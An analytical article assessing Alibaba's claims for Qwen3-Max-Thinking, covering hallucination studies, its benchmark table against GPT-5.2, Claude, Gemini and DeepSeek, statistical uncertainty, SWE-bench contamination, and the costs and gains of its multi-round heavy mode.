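A hallucination is a plausible statement that the evidence does not support. Alibaba's launch post says the search and memory tools "effectively mitigate hallucinations", and its news article says they "effectively reduce" them. Neither gives a figure, names a test or compares the model's answers with and without the tools. The model scored higher on HLE with tools, but that score counts correct answers and doesn't show how many of the wrong ones were hallucinations.

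*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how search affects hallucination in two of the models that Alibaba chose for comparison. It tested them in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. On the first three subjects, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, an answer counted as a hallucination if it used software packages or functions that did not exist. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

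| Subject | GPT-5.2-Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both averages substantially, although GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal cases and Claude on programming. It reduced invented sources much more than inaccurate reports of real ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but 51.6 percent of claims were still not supported by the source. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models could not open many PDF papers. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use.

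Search can also make a model less likely to decline a question that has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" One was a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. With search, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 62.2 to 72.8 percent, while the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined to answer fell from 53.3 to 51.2 percent.

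The drop was larger for questions that lacked necessary context, from 31.9 to 23.7 percent. One example is "What is the capital of Georgia?", since Georgia could be the country or the American state. A search will find a capital either way, but the better response is to ask which Georgia the user means.

Search therefore probably makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking more accurate on many factual questions, but neither study tested the model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The claim about memory is weaker. If the memory tool works like Chat Memory, it can stop the model from guessing a user's preferences, but it cannot correct a false statement about a court case.

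### Calling tools too often or too rarely

How much a tool helps also depends on whether the model calls it at the right time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) assessed the need for a tool separately for each model, since one model may be able to do a calculation unaided that another cannot. Qwen3-8B called a tool unnecessarily in 38.2 percent of arithmetic cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its more frequent mistake was failing to call a tool it needed, which happened in 17.9 percent of cases. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern. A general instruction to use tools more, or less, would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other.

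Alibaba's documentation includes an example in which the model probably didn't need the code interpreter. When asked for 12 to the power of 3, the model ran the interpreter once and used 1,355 tokens in total, although its answer also included the multiplication in a form simple enough to do on paper.

Training can encourage this habit when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, because unnecessary calls don't lower it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that rounds of tool calls grew by up to 65 percent during training with such a reward. Also rewarding efficiency cut the rounds by 66.7 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one, without reducing accuracy on mathematics. Alibaba has not said whether its feedback penalised unnecessary calls.

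## Alibaba's own scores on 19 benchmarks

Alibaba's claim of parity rests mainly on one table in its launch post, which compares Qwen3-Max-Thinking's scores in ordinary runs with those of four rivals. The figures appear below as Alibaba Cloud published them. Higher scores are better, bold marks the best score in each row, and a dash means Alibaba gave no score.

| Group | Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
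|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.5 | **89.8** | 85.0 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Redux | 92.8 | 95.0 | 95.6 | **95.9** | 94.5 |
| Knowledge | C-Eval | **93.7** | 90.5 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| Science (STEM) | GPQA | 87.4 | **92.4** | 87.0 | 91.9 | 82.4 |
| Science (STEM) | HLE | 30.2 | 35.5 | 30.8 | **37.5** | 25.1 |
| Reasoning | LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 84.8 | **90.7** | 80.8 |
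| Reasoning | HMMT February 2025 | 98.0 | **99.4** | – | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Reasoning | HMMT November 2025 | **94.7** | – | – | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Reasoning | IMOAnswerBench | 83.9 | **86.3** | 84.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| Agentic coding | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 80.0 | **80.9** | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| Agentic search | HLE with tools | **49.8** | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| Instruction following and alignment | IFBench | 70.9 | **75.4** | 58.0 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
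| Instruction following and alignment | MultiChallenge | 63.3 | 57.9 | 54.2 | **64.2** | 47.3 |
| Instruction following and alignment | Arena-Hard v2 | **90.2** | 80.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 66.5 |
| Tool use | Tau² Bench | 82.1 | 80.9 | **85.7** | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| Tool use | BFCL-V4 | 67.7 | 63.1 | **77.5** | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| Tool use | Vita Bench | 40.9 | 38.2 | **56.3** | 51.6 | 44.1 |
| Tool use | DeepPlanning | 28.7 | **44.6** | 33.9 | 23.3 | 21.6 |
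| Long context | AA-LCR | 68.7 | 72.7 | **74.0** | 70.7 | 65.0 |

### What each test measures

As in reinforcement learning, a program can mark most of these tests, and another language model judges answers that can take many forms.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in 14 subjects, mostly with ten options | Share correct | University of Waterloo researchers and others |
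| MMLU-Redux | Questions from an older exam-style test, MMLU, rechecked by hand for errors | Share correct | Team led from the University of Edinburgh |
| C-Eval | Chinese-language exam questions in 52 subjects | Share correct | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and others |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry questions that are hard to answer by web search | Share correct | Team led from New York University |
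| HLE | Expert-written questions in many subjects, with or without tools | Share correct | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming-contest problems, sorted by publication date | Share of programs that pass hidden tests | Researchers at UC Berkeley, MIT and Cornell |
| HMMT | Short-answer problems from two sittings of a secondary-school contest | Share correct | Students at Harvard and MIT |
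| IMOAnswerBench | 400 olympiad-level problems with short answers | Share correct | Google DeepMind |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects | Share of fixes that pass hidden tests | Princeton-led team; OpenAI organised the selection |
| IFBench | Requests with unusual conditions, such as exact word counts | Code checks each condition | Allen Institute for AI and others |
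| MultiChallenge | Conversations in which the last reply must respect earlier turns | Language-model judge | Scale AI |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Difficult user requests and creative writing | Win rate against a fixed model's answers, decided by a language-model judge | LMArena researchers |
| Tau² Bench | Customer-service conversations with a simulated user | Share of cases resolved correctly | Sierra |
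| BFCL-V4 | Calls to software functions, including search and memory | Weighted average over several kinds of task | UC Berkeley |
| Vita Bench | Food delivery, local services and travel bookings for a simulated user | Language-model judge with a checklist | Meituan |
| DeepPlanning | Travel and shopping plans under time and budget limits | Share of plans with no errors | Alibaba's Qwen Team |
| AA-LCR | 100 questions, each on documents totalling about 100,000 tokens | Language model compares the answer with a reference | Artificial Analysis |

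Google, OpenAI and Alibaba each helped create one of these benchmarks, but none of their models came first on its own company's benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude on Google's IMOAnswerBench, Claude narrowly beat GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create, and GPT-5.2 led Alibaba's DeepPlanning by more than ten points.

### Wins, losses and averages

Qwen3-Max-Thinking has the best score on four of the 19 benchmarks: C-Eval, the November HMMT, HLE with tools and Arena-Hard v2. The three American models lead on five each, and DeepSeek V3.2 leads on none. By this count, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is almost level with the models Alibaba claimed it matched.

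Its head-to-head record is weaker. In the next table, the mean gap is Qwen's score minus the rival's, averaged over the tests that have scores for both. The last column gives the average size of the gap, regardless of which model scored higher.

| Rival | Tests shared | Qwen ahead | Qwen behind | Mean gap | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 18 | 7 | 11 | −1.0 | 4.4 |
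| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 7 | 10 | −0.4 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 8 | 11 | −1.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 17 | 2 | +5.7 | 6.2 |

Qwen lost to each American model on most tests, but its average deficit was small. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro on only 7 of 18 tests, the same record that Qwen had against GPT-5.2. The scores of any two of these three models differed by an average of 4.6 to 5.7 points, so Qwen was about as far from each of the other two as they were from each other. DeepSeek V3.2 was clearly further behind.

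"Comparable" is therefore a fair description if it means that Qwen scored in the same range as the three American models on this selection of tests, but not if it means "equally good at everything". Qwen scored below all three on MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux, HLE without tools, SWE-bench Verified and AA-LCR, and it came last of the five models on MMLU-Redux.

Averages within each of Alibaba's benchmark groups show where the model was strong. The figures are again Qwen's score minus the rival's, leaving out tests for which Alibaba gave no rival score.

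| Group | Against GPT-5.2 | Against Claude | Against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −0.2 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| Science (STEM) | −5.2 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
| Reasoning | −1.9 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Agentic coding | −4.7 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| Agentic search | +4.3 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| Instruction following and alignment | +3.5 | +11.8 | +2.7 |
| Tool use | −1.9 | −8.5 | −3.4 |
| Long context | −4.0 | −5.3 | −2.0 |

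The model led all three in search and instruction following but trailed all three in five of the other six groups. The overall averages are therefore close in large part because of two of its strongest results, on HLE with tools and Arena-Hard v2.

Qwen lost to GPT-5.2 on every science, mathematics and programming test for which both had a score: GPQA, HLE without tools, LiveCodeBench, the February HMMT, IMOAnswerBench and SWE-bench Verified. Its seven wins over GPT-5.2 all came in other areas. Alibaba Cloud's news article called the model "competitive" in areas "including solving science, math, and coding questions", which is defensible because most of the deficits were under five points.

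### The largest gaps

Qwen's biggest lead over GPT-5.2 was on Arena-Hard v2, at 90.2 to 80.6. These scores are win rates decided by a language-model judge, and such judges often rate long or heavily formatted answers higher. The benchmark's makers offer a correction for style, but Alibaba didn't say in its Alibaba Cloud post whether it used the correction or which model was the judge. Without this benchmark, Qwen's average deficit grows to 1.6 points against GPT-5.2, 1.3 against Claude and 1.9 against Gemini.

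Qwen beat GPT-5.2 on Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge, where a language model judges the answers. On IFBench, the third test in the group, code checks whether the answer met each condition, and GPT-5.2 was ahead by 4.5 points. Qwen may be better at conversation and worse at exact constraints. It may also have learned a style that model judges score highly, since Alibaba used model-based feedback in training. Qwen beat Claude by at least nine points on all three tests, regardless of how they were scored.

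GPT-5.2's largest lead over Qwen was on DeepPlanning, where it scored 44.6 to Qwen's 28.7. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in Alibaba's Qwen Team built the test and describe it in *DeepPlanning*. In the travel half, the model must schedule a trip of several days to the minute, with costs. It has to look up transport, hotels, restaurants and opening hours in a database, and it may find that an attraction is closed on the planned day or a flight is nearly full. In the shopping half, it must fill a basket that meets the user's requirements and budget. A coupon can make a basket of more expensive goods the cheapest overall. The researchers adjusted the databases so that each task has exactly one best solution.

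The scores are low because a plan counts as correct only if nothing is wrong with it. Qwen's travel plans met all of the user's personal requirements 61.7 percent of the time, but only 13.8 percent were also free of practical errors such as overlapping activities or wrong totals. GPT-5.2 got 35.0 percent of its travel plans fully correct. The shopping scores were closer, at 43.5 percent for Qwen and 54.2 percent for GPT-5.2. The figure in Alibaba's table is the average of the travel and shopping scores.

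This averaging also explains Qwen's apparent win over Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro got only 0.7 percent of the travel plans fully right but did slightly better than Qwen at shopping. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't in Alibaba's table, averaged 28.8, level with Qwen. Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times, so bad luck in a single run can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's result.

The rivals ranked very differently on Vita Bench, where Claude scored 56.3, Gemini 51.6, Qwen 40.9 and GPT-5.2 38.2. Vita Bench and DeepPlanning both involve bookings and purchases through software tools. But DeepPlanning gives the whole request at the start, while in Vita Bench the model must also deal with a simulated customer who may reveal what they want only gradually. A company choosing a model for a booking service would learn little from Qwen's average over the two tests.

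SWE-bench Verified requires a model to work on an existing software project rather than solve a self-contained puzzle. Claude scored 80.9 to Qwen's 75.3, a lead of 28 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 led Qwen by 23 or 24 tasks. Coding is one of the main commercial uses of these models, but a simple average of the table gives SWE-bench Verified the same weight as each HMMT contest.

### Alibaba's choice of tests and settings

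Alibaba chose the tests, and a different selection would change the counts. When Alibaba Cloud later launched Qwen3.5, it published a table that included Qwen3-Max-Thinking and the same American models, and added SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from many more subjects than GPQA. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 67.3, below GPT-5.2 at 67.9, Claude at 70.6 and Gemini at 74.0. Including SuperGPQA in January would have added one loss against each American model. Alibaba did include at least one bad result in January, on DeepPlanning.

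One of Qwen's four first places depends on a missing score. Alibaba gave no figure for GPT-5.2 on the November HMMT, where Qwen scored 94.7. In *Some errors were found in the model evaluation【Important】*, a Hugging Face discussion about another developer's results, Alicia-Ross collected scores that various companies had published for the same rivals. GPT-5.2's scores on this contest ranged from 95.83 to 100, and the 100 came from Alibaba's later table for Qwen3.5. Any of these scores would put GPT-5.2 ahead, leaving Qwen with three first places and wins over GPT-5.2 on 7 of the 19 benchmarks. Claude's score is also missing, and the 93.3 in the later table would give Qwen one more win over Claude.

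Alibaba's news article names GPT-5.2's highest setting, xhigh, but not every row used it. Zhang and colleagues list their DeepPlanning result of 44.6 under "GPT-5.2-high", one level lower. Qwen lost to GPT-5.2 by its widest margin on this benchmark.

Differences in settings can reverse a result. In the discussion that Alicia-Ross began, a representative of the other developer defended a score of 71.8 for GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified. That score came from the benchmark's official leaderboard, where the model ran at high effort. Alibaba's table lists 80.0 for GPT-5.2, so Qwen's 75.3 beats the leaderboard score but trails the one in the table.

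Reasoning effort may not fully explain that difference. A coding model works inside a program, often called a harness, that gives it instructions and tools, and companies usually tune their harness for their own model. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the official leaderboard gives every model the same system prompt, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't measure what a model can do with a better prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 came first on that leaderboard and GPT-5.2 sixth, although they were less than a point apart in Alibaba's table.

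Tau² Bench has a similar problem. Alibaba listed scores of 80.9 for GPT-5.2 and 85.7 for Claude, while the Chinese company StepFun reported 85.5 and 92.5. StepFun's representative attributed such differences to repairs that some companies had made to the test. Alibaba's later table listed 87.1 for GPT-5.2 and 91.6 for Claude. Qwen's 82.1 is 1.2 points above GPT-5.2's score in Alibaba's first set of figures, but below it in the other two. Comparing Qwen with those later or outside figures may be unfair, however, because its own score might also have risen on the repaired test.

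Alibaba does not appear to have consistently understated its rivals' scores. On LiveCodeBench, it reported 90.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.8 for Claude, higher than the 87.4 and 82.2 reported by Moonshot, another Chinese company. For DeepSeek V3.2, it reported 80.8, lower than DeepSeek's own 83.3. Alicia-Ross pointed out that Alibaba had used only problems from February to May 2025, while the usual version of the test begins in August 2024, so these figures may come from different sets of problems.

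Alibaba, StepFun, Moonshot and Zhipu all reported a score of exactly 86.3 for GPT-5.2 on IMOAnswerBench. Independent runs would probably have differed by at least a few tenths of a point, so some of the companies likely copied a published figure, and their agreement does not necessarily confirm the score.

Alibaba may have explained some of its settings in notes. Its table has numbered marks beside six of the 19 rows: both HLE rows, Arena-Hard v2, Tau² Bench, BFCL-V4 and DeepPlanning. The version of the post on Alibaba Cloud's website keeps the marks but omits the notes, so its readers cannot tell what conditions applied to those rows.

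### How much of a gap could be chance

Even with identical settings, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. GPQA is a good example because it is small. Alibaba's table labels the benchmark only "GPQA", but companies normally report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen for quality and difficulty. On that subset, one question is worth about half a point, and Qwen's 87.4 corresponds to 173 correct answers.

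The standard error is the usual measure of how much a score would vary if the test contained a different random set of similar questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Qwen, the standard error is √(0.874 × 0.126 / 198) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the model's true level roughly 95 percent of the time, so Qwen's true level on questions of this kind could plausibly be between about 83 and 92 percent.

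GPT-5.2 scored 92.4 on the same test, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.4² + 1.9²), or about 3 points. The five-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Qwen's 0.4-point lead over Claude is less than one question, which is too small to show that either model is better.

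However, both models answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can separate them. GPT-5.2's lead is ten questions. If there were 20 such questions, GPT-5.2 must have got 15 right and Qwen 5, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. If there were 40, the split would be 25 to 15, and the chance would be about 15 percent. Alibaba published only totals, so outsiders can't tell how many there were.

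Larger tests can detect much smaller differences. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and a standard error of about 0.3 points, so GPT-5.2's 1.7-point lead there is stronger evidence of a real difference than its 5-point lead on GPQA, although a user would be unlikely to notice a 1.7-point gap. AA-LCR has only 100 questions and a standard error of nearly 5 points, so Qwen's 5.3-point deficit to Claude could easily be chance. On the February HMMT, which had 30 problems, Qwen trailed GPT-5.2 by 1.4 points. That is less than half the value of one problem, so the gap can only appear when a company averages several attempts.

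The choice of tests also adds uncertainty. Qwen's gaps to GPT-5.2 range from −15.9 to +9.6 points. If the 18 shared tests were a random sample of all the tests Alibaba could have used, the standard error of the mean gap would be about 1.3 points. The mean gap is only one point, so the table cannot establish which model is better overall. It can show differences on particular tasks, such as DeepPlanning, where the gap is far too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the small number of plans.

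### Leaked answers and saturated tests

None of these calculations help if the answers were in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Most of the tests in the table can be contaminated because their questions are public and training data comes largely from the web. Researchers have found the most evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified.

Each task in that benchmark is a problem that the developers of a GitHub project have already fixed. The model gets the problem description and the old code, writes a fix, and passes only if the project's tests succeed. The official fix is usually public, as are many discussions of it.

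OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 but stopped using it less than a month after Alibaba's launch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

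About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9, within three points of that, which leaves little room to improve by solving sound tasks alone.

OpenAI's second reason was that models had seen the solutions. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to draw out what they remembered. The chat version of GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix for one task from a short fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a third task from its identification number alone. OpenAI did not test a Qwen model.

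Such knowledge can make a nearly impossible task easy. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, more than GPT-5.2's 4.7-point lead over Qwen. But Qwen may have benefited in the same way, perhaps on the same tasks, so this doesn't prove that the lead came from memory.

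*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found leakage by a different method. Experts split each problem description into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from general to specific, to models that could not see the project's code. After each round, the experts checked whether a model had mentioned details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested did so on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and on more than 18 percent it recalled parts of the official fix or the tests.

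A model may recognise a task without knowing its solution, and it may know a famous project well without having seen the benchmark. A 2025 study by Liang and colleagues addressed this by comparing SWE-bench with other code. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models recalled the relevant file paths up to 76 percent of the time for the benchmark and up to 53 percent for outside projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites the same study as finding that models reproduce the benchmark's official fixes far more often than matched code from elsewhere. Familiarity with popular software therefore explains only part of these results.

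Replacing the benchmark has proved difficult. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The best systems now solve almost all of it, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges that it cannot rule out memorisation, because the fixes were public before the models came out.

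This makes SWE-bench Verified weaker evidence for comparing the models in Alibaba's table. Qwen's deficit may overstate its weakness if its rivals had memorized more solutions, or understate it if Qwen had. The result still has some value, because models have to write working code to pass, but memorization and faulty tests could easily produce a five-point gap.

The other tests have had less scrutiny of this kind, and their exposure varies. MMLU-Redux and C-Eval have been freely available for years. GPQA's makers put their questions in a password-protected file and asked people not to post them in plain text, which reduces but cannot prevent accidental leakage. Google DeepMind altered many of the olympiad problems in IMOAnswerBench to make memorised answers less useful. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, and Alibaba helped by choosing a late window, but even the newest of those problems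 had been public for about eight months when Qwen3-Max-Thinking came out.

The November HMMT took place about two months before Alibaba's launch, so it is probably the mathematics test in the table least affected by leaked answers. Qwen scored 3.3 points lower on it than on the February contest, Gemini 4.2 points lower and DeepSeek 2.3. Memorisation of the older problems could explain these drops, but so could a single hard question in November, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Qwen's drop was smaller than Gemini's, which gives no reason to think that Qwen's strong mathematics results owed more to leaked answers than Gemini's did.

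Some tests also had little room left to separate the models. All five scored above 90 on MMLU-Redux, C-Eval and, where Alibaba gave a score, both HMMT contests. Close scores on such tests are weak evidence of parity, because a much stronger model could gain only a few points. A small gap in scores can also mean a large difference in error rates. Qwen was 3.1 points behind Gemini on MMLU-Redux but made about three-quarters more mistakes, with 7.2 percent of its answers wrong compared with Gemini's 4.1 percent.

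## Test-time scaling that learns from earlier attempts

Alibaba's table of 19 benchmarks gives scores from ordinary runs. For five of those benchmarks, the company also published scores for its multi-round heavy mode and for standard parallel sampling and aggregation, and said the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens.

### Why extra attempts bring less and less

In parallel sampling, the N attempts at a problem differ because the software picks each token partly at random. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get one answer from them. A program can pick the most common answer or run tests on each candidate, or a language model can choose the best one.

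Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one. If three independent attempts each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. But if each has a 40 percent chance and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, the majority is right about 35 percent of the time.

In practice, one model's attempts are not independent, because they tend to contain the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, gives a formula for the effect:

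N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, and N_eff is the equivalent number of independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, sixteen as 2.9, and an unlimited number as only 3.3. In the study, giving each attempt a different strategy to make the errors less alike did not help.

Reasoning models may be especially prone to repeating the same mistake across attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model's errors cluster on the same wrong answers, which voting cannot correct. But reasoning also makes errors rarer, and the evidence that clustering reduced the benefit of voting was only suggestive.

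Parallel attempts also waste effort. In *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model keeps deriving the same intermediate results and running into the same dead ends, because each attempt starts from nothing. On hard problems, this wastes a lot of computation. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, sixteen attempts include a correct solution only 1.6 percent of the time. Once a model has solved the easier problems, each further one often takes exponentially more computation, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

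### Alibaba's multi-round procedure

Heavy mode keeps N small and spends the saved tokens on further rounds. Alibaba Cloud described it in one paragraph of its launch post, which leaves a gap at every step:

1. The model makes N attempts at the problem in parallel. Alibaba said that it limits N but did not give the number.
2. In the take-experience step, heavy mode condenses the attempts into short lessons. Alibaba did not publish the instructions for this step, the length of the lessons or an example of one.
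3. The model starts a new round of attempts with the lessons in its context window. Alibaba did not say whether lessons from several rounds accumulate or each round's lessons replace the last.
4. In the new round, the model is supposed to skip known conclusions and work on what is still uncertain. Alibaba did not explain how the model decides what is settled when it has no answer key.
5. The process repeats. Alibaba gave neither the number of rounds nor a rule for stopping.
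6. Heavy mode returns one answer. It could come from a vote, a model's judgement or a single last attempt, but Alibaba did not say which.

VentureBeat wrote that the model could recognise a failing line of reasoning "without needing to fully traverse it", but Alibaba did not mention any way to cut an attempt short. In Alibaba's account, the model learns from past rounds, so a later attempt can avoid a dead end that an earlier one has already explored.

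Wang and colleagues' paper includes a simple model of why lessons might help. Suppose a solution needs five intermediate results, and each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each one. A single attempt finds all five only once in 32 tries, so four separate attempts include a complete solution 12 percent of the time. If every result carries over to the next attempt, the model only has to find each one at least once in four attempts, and the chance rises to 72 percent:

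separate attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴ ≈ 0.12

shared results: (1 − 0.5⁴)⁵ ≈ 0.72

This calculation assumes that every lesson is correct and that none distracts the model. It also updates the lessons after every attempt, more often than heavy mode does.

### An illustrative token budget

If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, sixteen parallel attempts take 320,000 tokens, and so do four rounds of four. With four rounds, the last four attempts can draw on the twelve before them.

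Copying those twelve attempts into the prompt would take 240,000 tokens. The model's context window holds about 256,000, which would leave little room for the question and a new attempt. Twelve lessons of 1,000 tokens each would take only 12,000. Alibaba's phrase "higher context efficiency" refers to this saving.

Writing and using the lessons also takes tokens. To write them, the model has to read the first twelve attempts, which adds 240,000 input tokens, and then generate 12,000 tokens. If the lessons accumulate, the model has to read 4,000 tokens of them for each attempt in the second round, 8,000 in the third and 12,000 in the fourth, or 96,000 in total for the twelve attempts in those rounds.

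| Way of counting | Sixteen parallel attempts | Four rounds of four |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 320,000 | 332,000 |
| Tokens it reads and writes | 320,000 | 668,000 |

The table leaves out the question itself and covers the case where a simple vote decides among the parallel attempts. If a language model had to read all sixteen to choose the best, parallel sampling would also require a lot of reading.

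At the model's launch prices, an input token cost a fifth as much as an output token, so the multi-round plan would add about 25 percent to the bill. Because Alibaba did not say which tokens it had counted, "roughly the same token consumption" could mean an almost equal bill or a noticeably higher one.

### Splitting the gains

The table below shows the equal-compute results alongside scores from ordinary runs. The fifth column shows how much parallel sampling improved on an ordinary run, and the last shows how much heavy mode improved on parallel sampling.

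| Benchmark | Ordinary run | Parallel sampling | Heavy mode | Gain from sampling more | Further gain from heavy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| HLE | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | +3.9 | +2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | +5.6 | +2.0 |
| Average | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.1 | +3.6 | +2.6 |

The fifth pair of scores, 55.8 and 58.3 on HLE with tools, shows a similar further gain of 2.5 points.

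Nearly three-fifths of the average improvement came from sampling more attempts, which any developer can do with any model. On IMOAnswerBench the share was almost three-quarters. LiveCodeBench was the only benchmark where the new method contributed more than the extra attempts. Parallel sampling uses many times as many tokens as an ordinary run, but heavy mode's further gain takes few or no additional tokens if Alibaba's token count is right. An extra 2 to 3 points for about the same number of tokens would be useful, especially on tests where the model already scores around 90.

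Some press accounts gave the new method too much credit. VentureBeat called the improvements on GPQA and LiveCodeBench "massive performance jumps", although they were 2.5 and 3.4 points. QbitAI (量子位) reported that the method beat parallel sampling, but its evidence was that the model scored 58.3 on HLE with tools, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The lower scores came from ordinary runs of those models, so they cannot show whether the new method works better than parallel sampling for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. QbitAI also highlighted the 91.5 on IMOAnswerBench as the best score of any model, but Qwen had already reached 89.5 with parallel sampling alone, above every rival's ordinary score.

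### Weak points in the equal-cost comparison

Alibaba published no token counts or error bars. If its GPQA test was the usual 198-question version, heavy mode's gain over parallel sampling is about five questions. Neither score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 198, so Alibaba probably averaged several runs, but it did not say how many or how much they varied. If heavy mode had corrected ten of parallel sampling's wrong answers and missed five that parallel sampling got right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time.

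The consistency of the results is better evidence. If the two methods were equally good, heavy mode would win all five comparisons only about 3 percent of the time. That figure is right only if the five tests are independent, but two of them use HLE questions. Alibaba also chose which results to publish.

The strength of the baseline matters as much as chance. Alibaba did not say how it aggregated the parallel attempts, and a poor method can reject correct answers the model has already found. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, using 100 LiveCodeBench problems and five cheaper models. Each model wrote three programs per problem. Of the 500 final submissions, 376 were correct when each model judged its own programs, compared with 453 when software chose the program that passed the most of the problem's published examples.

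That is a difference of 15 percentage points from the same set of programs, more than four times heavy mode's gain on LiveCodeBench. Much of the loss occurred when the judging step returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions without extra computation. The choice between judging and voting mattered much less in mathematics, where judging produced 186 correct answers out of 292 and voting produced 182.

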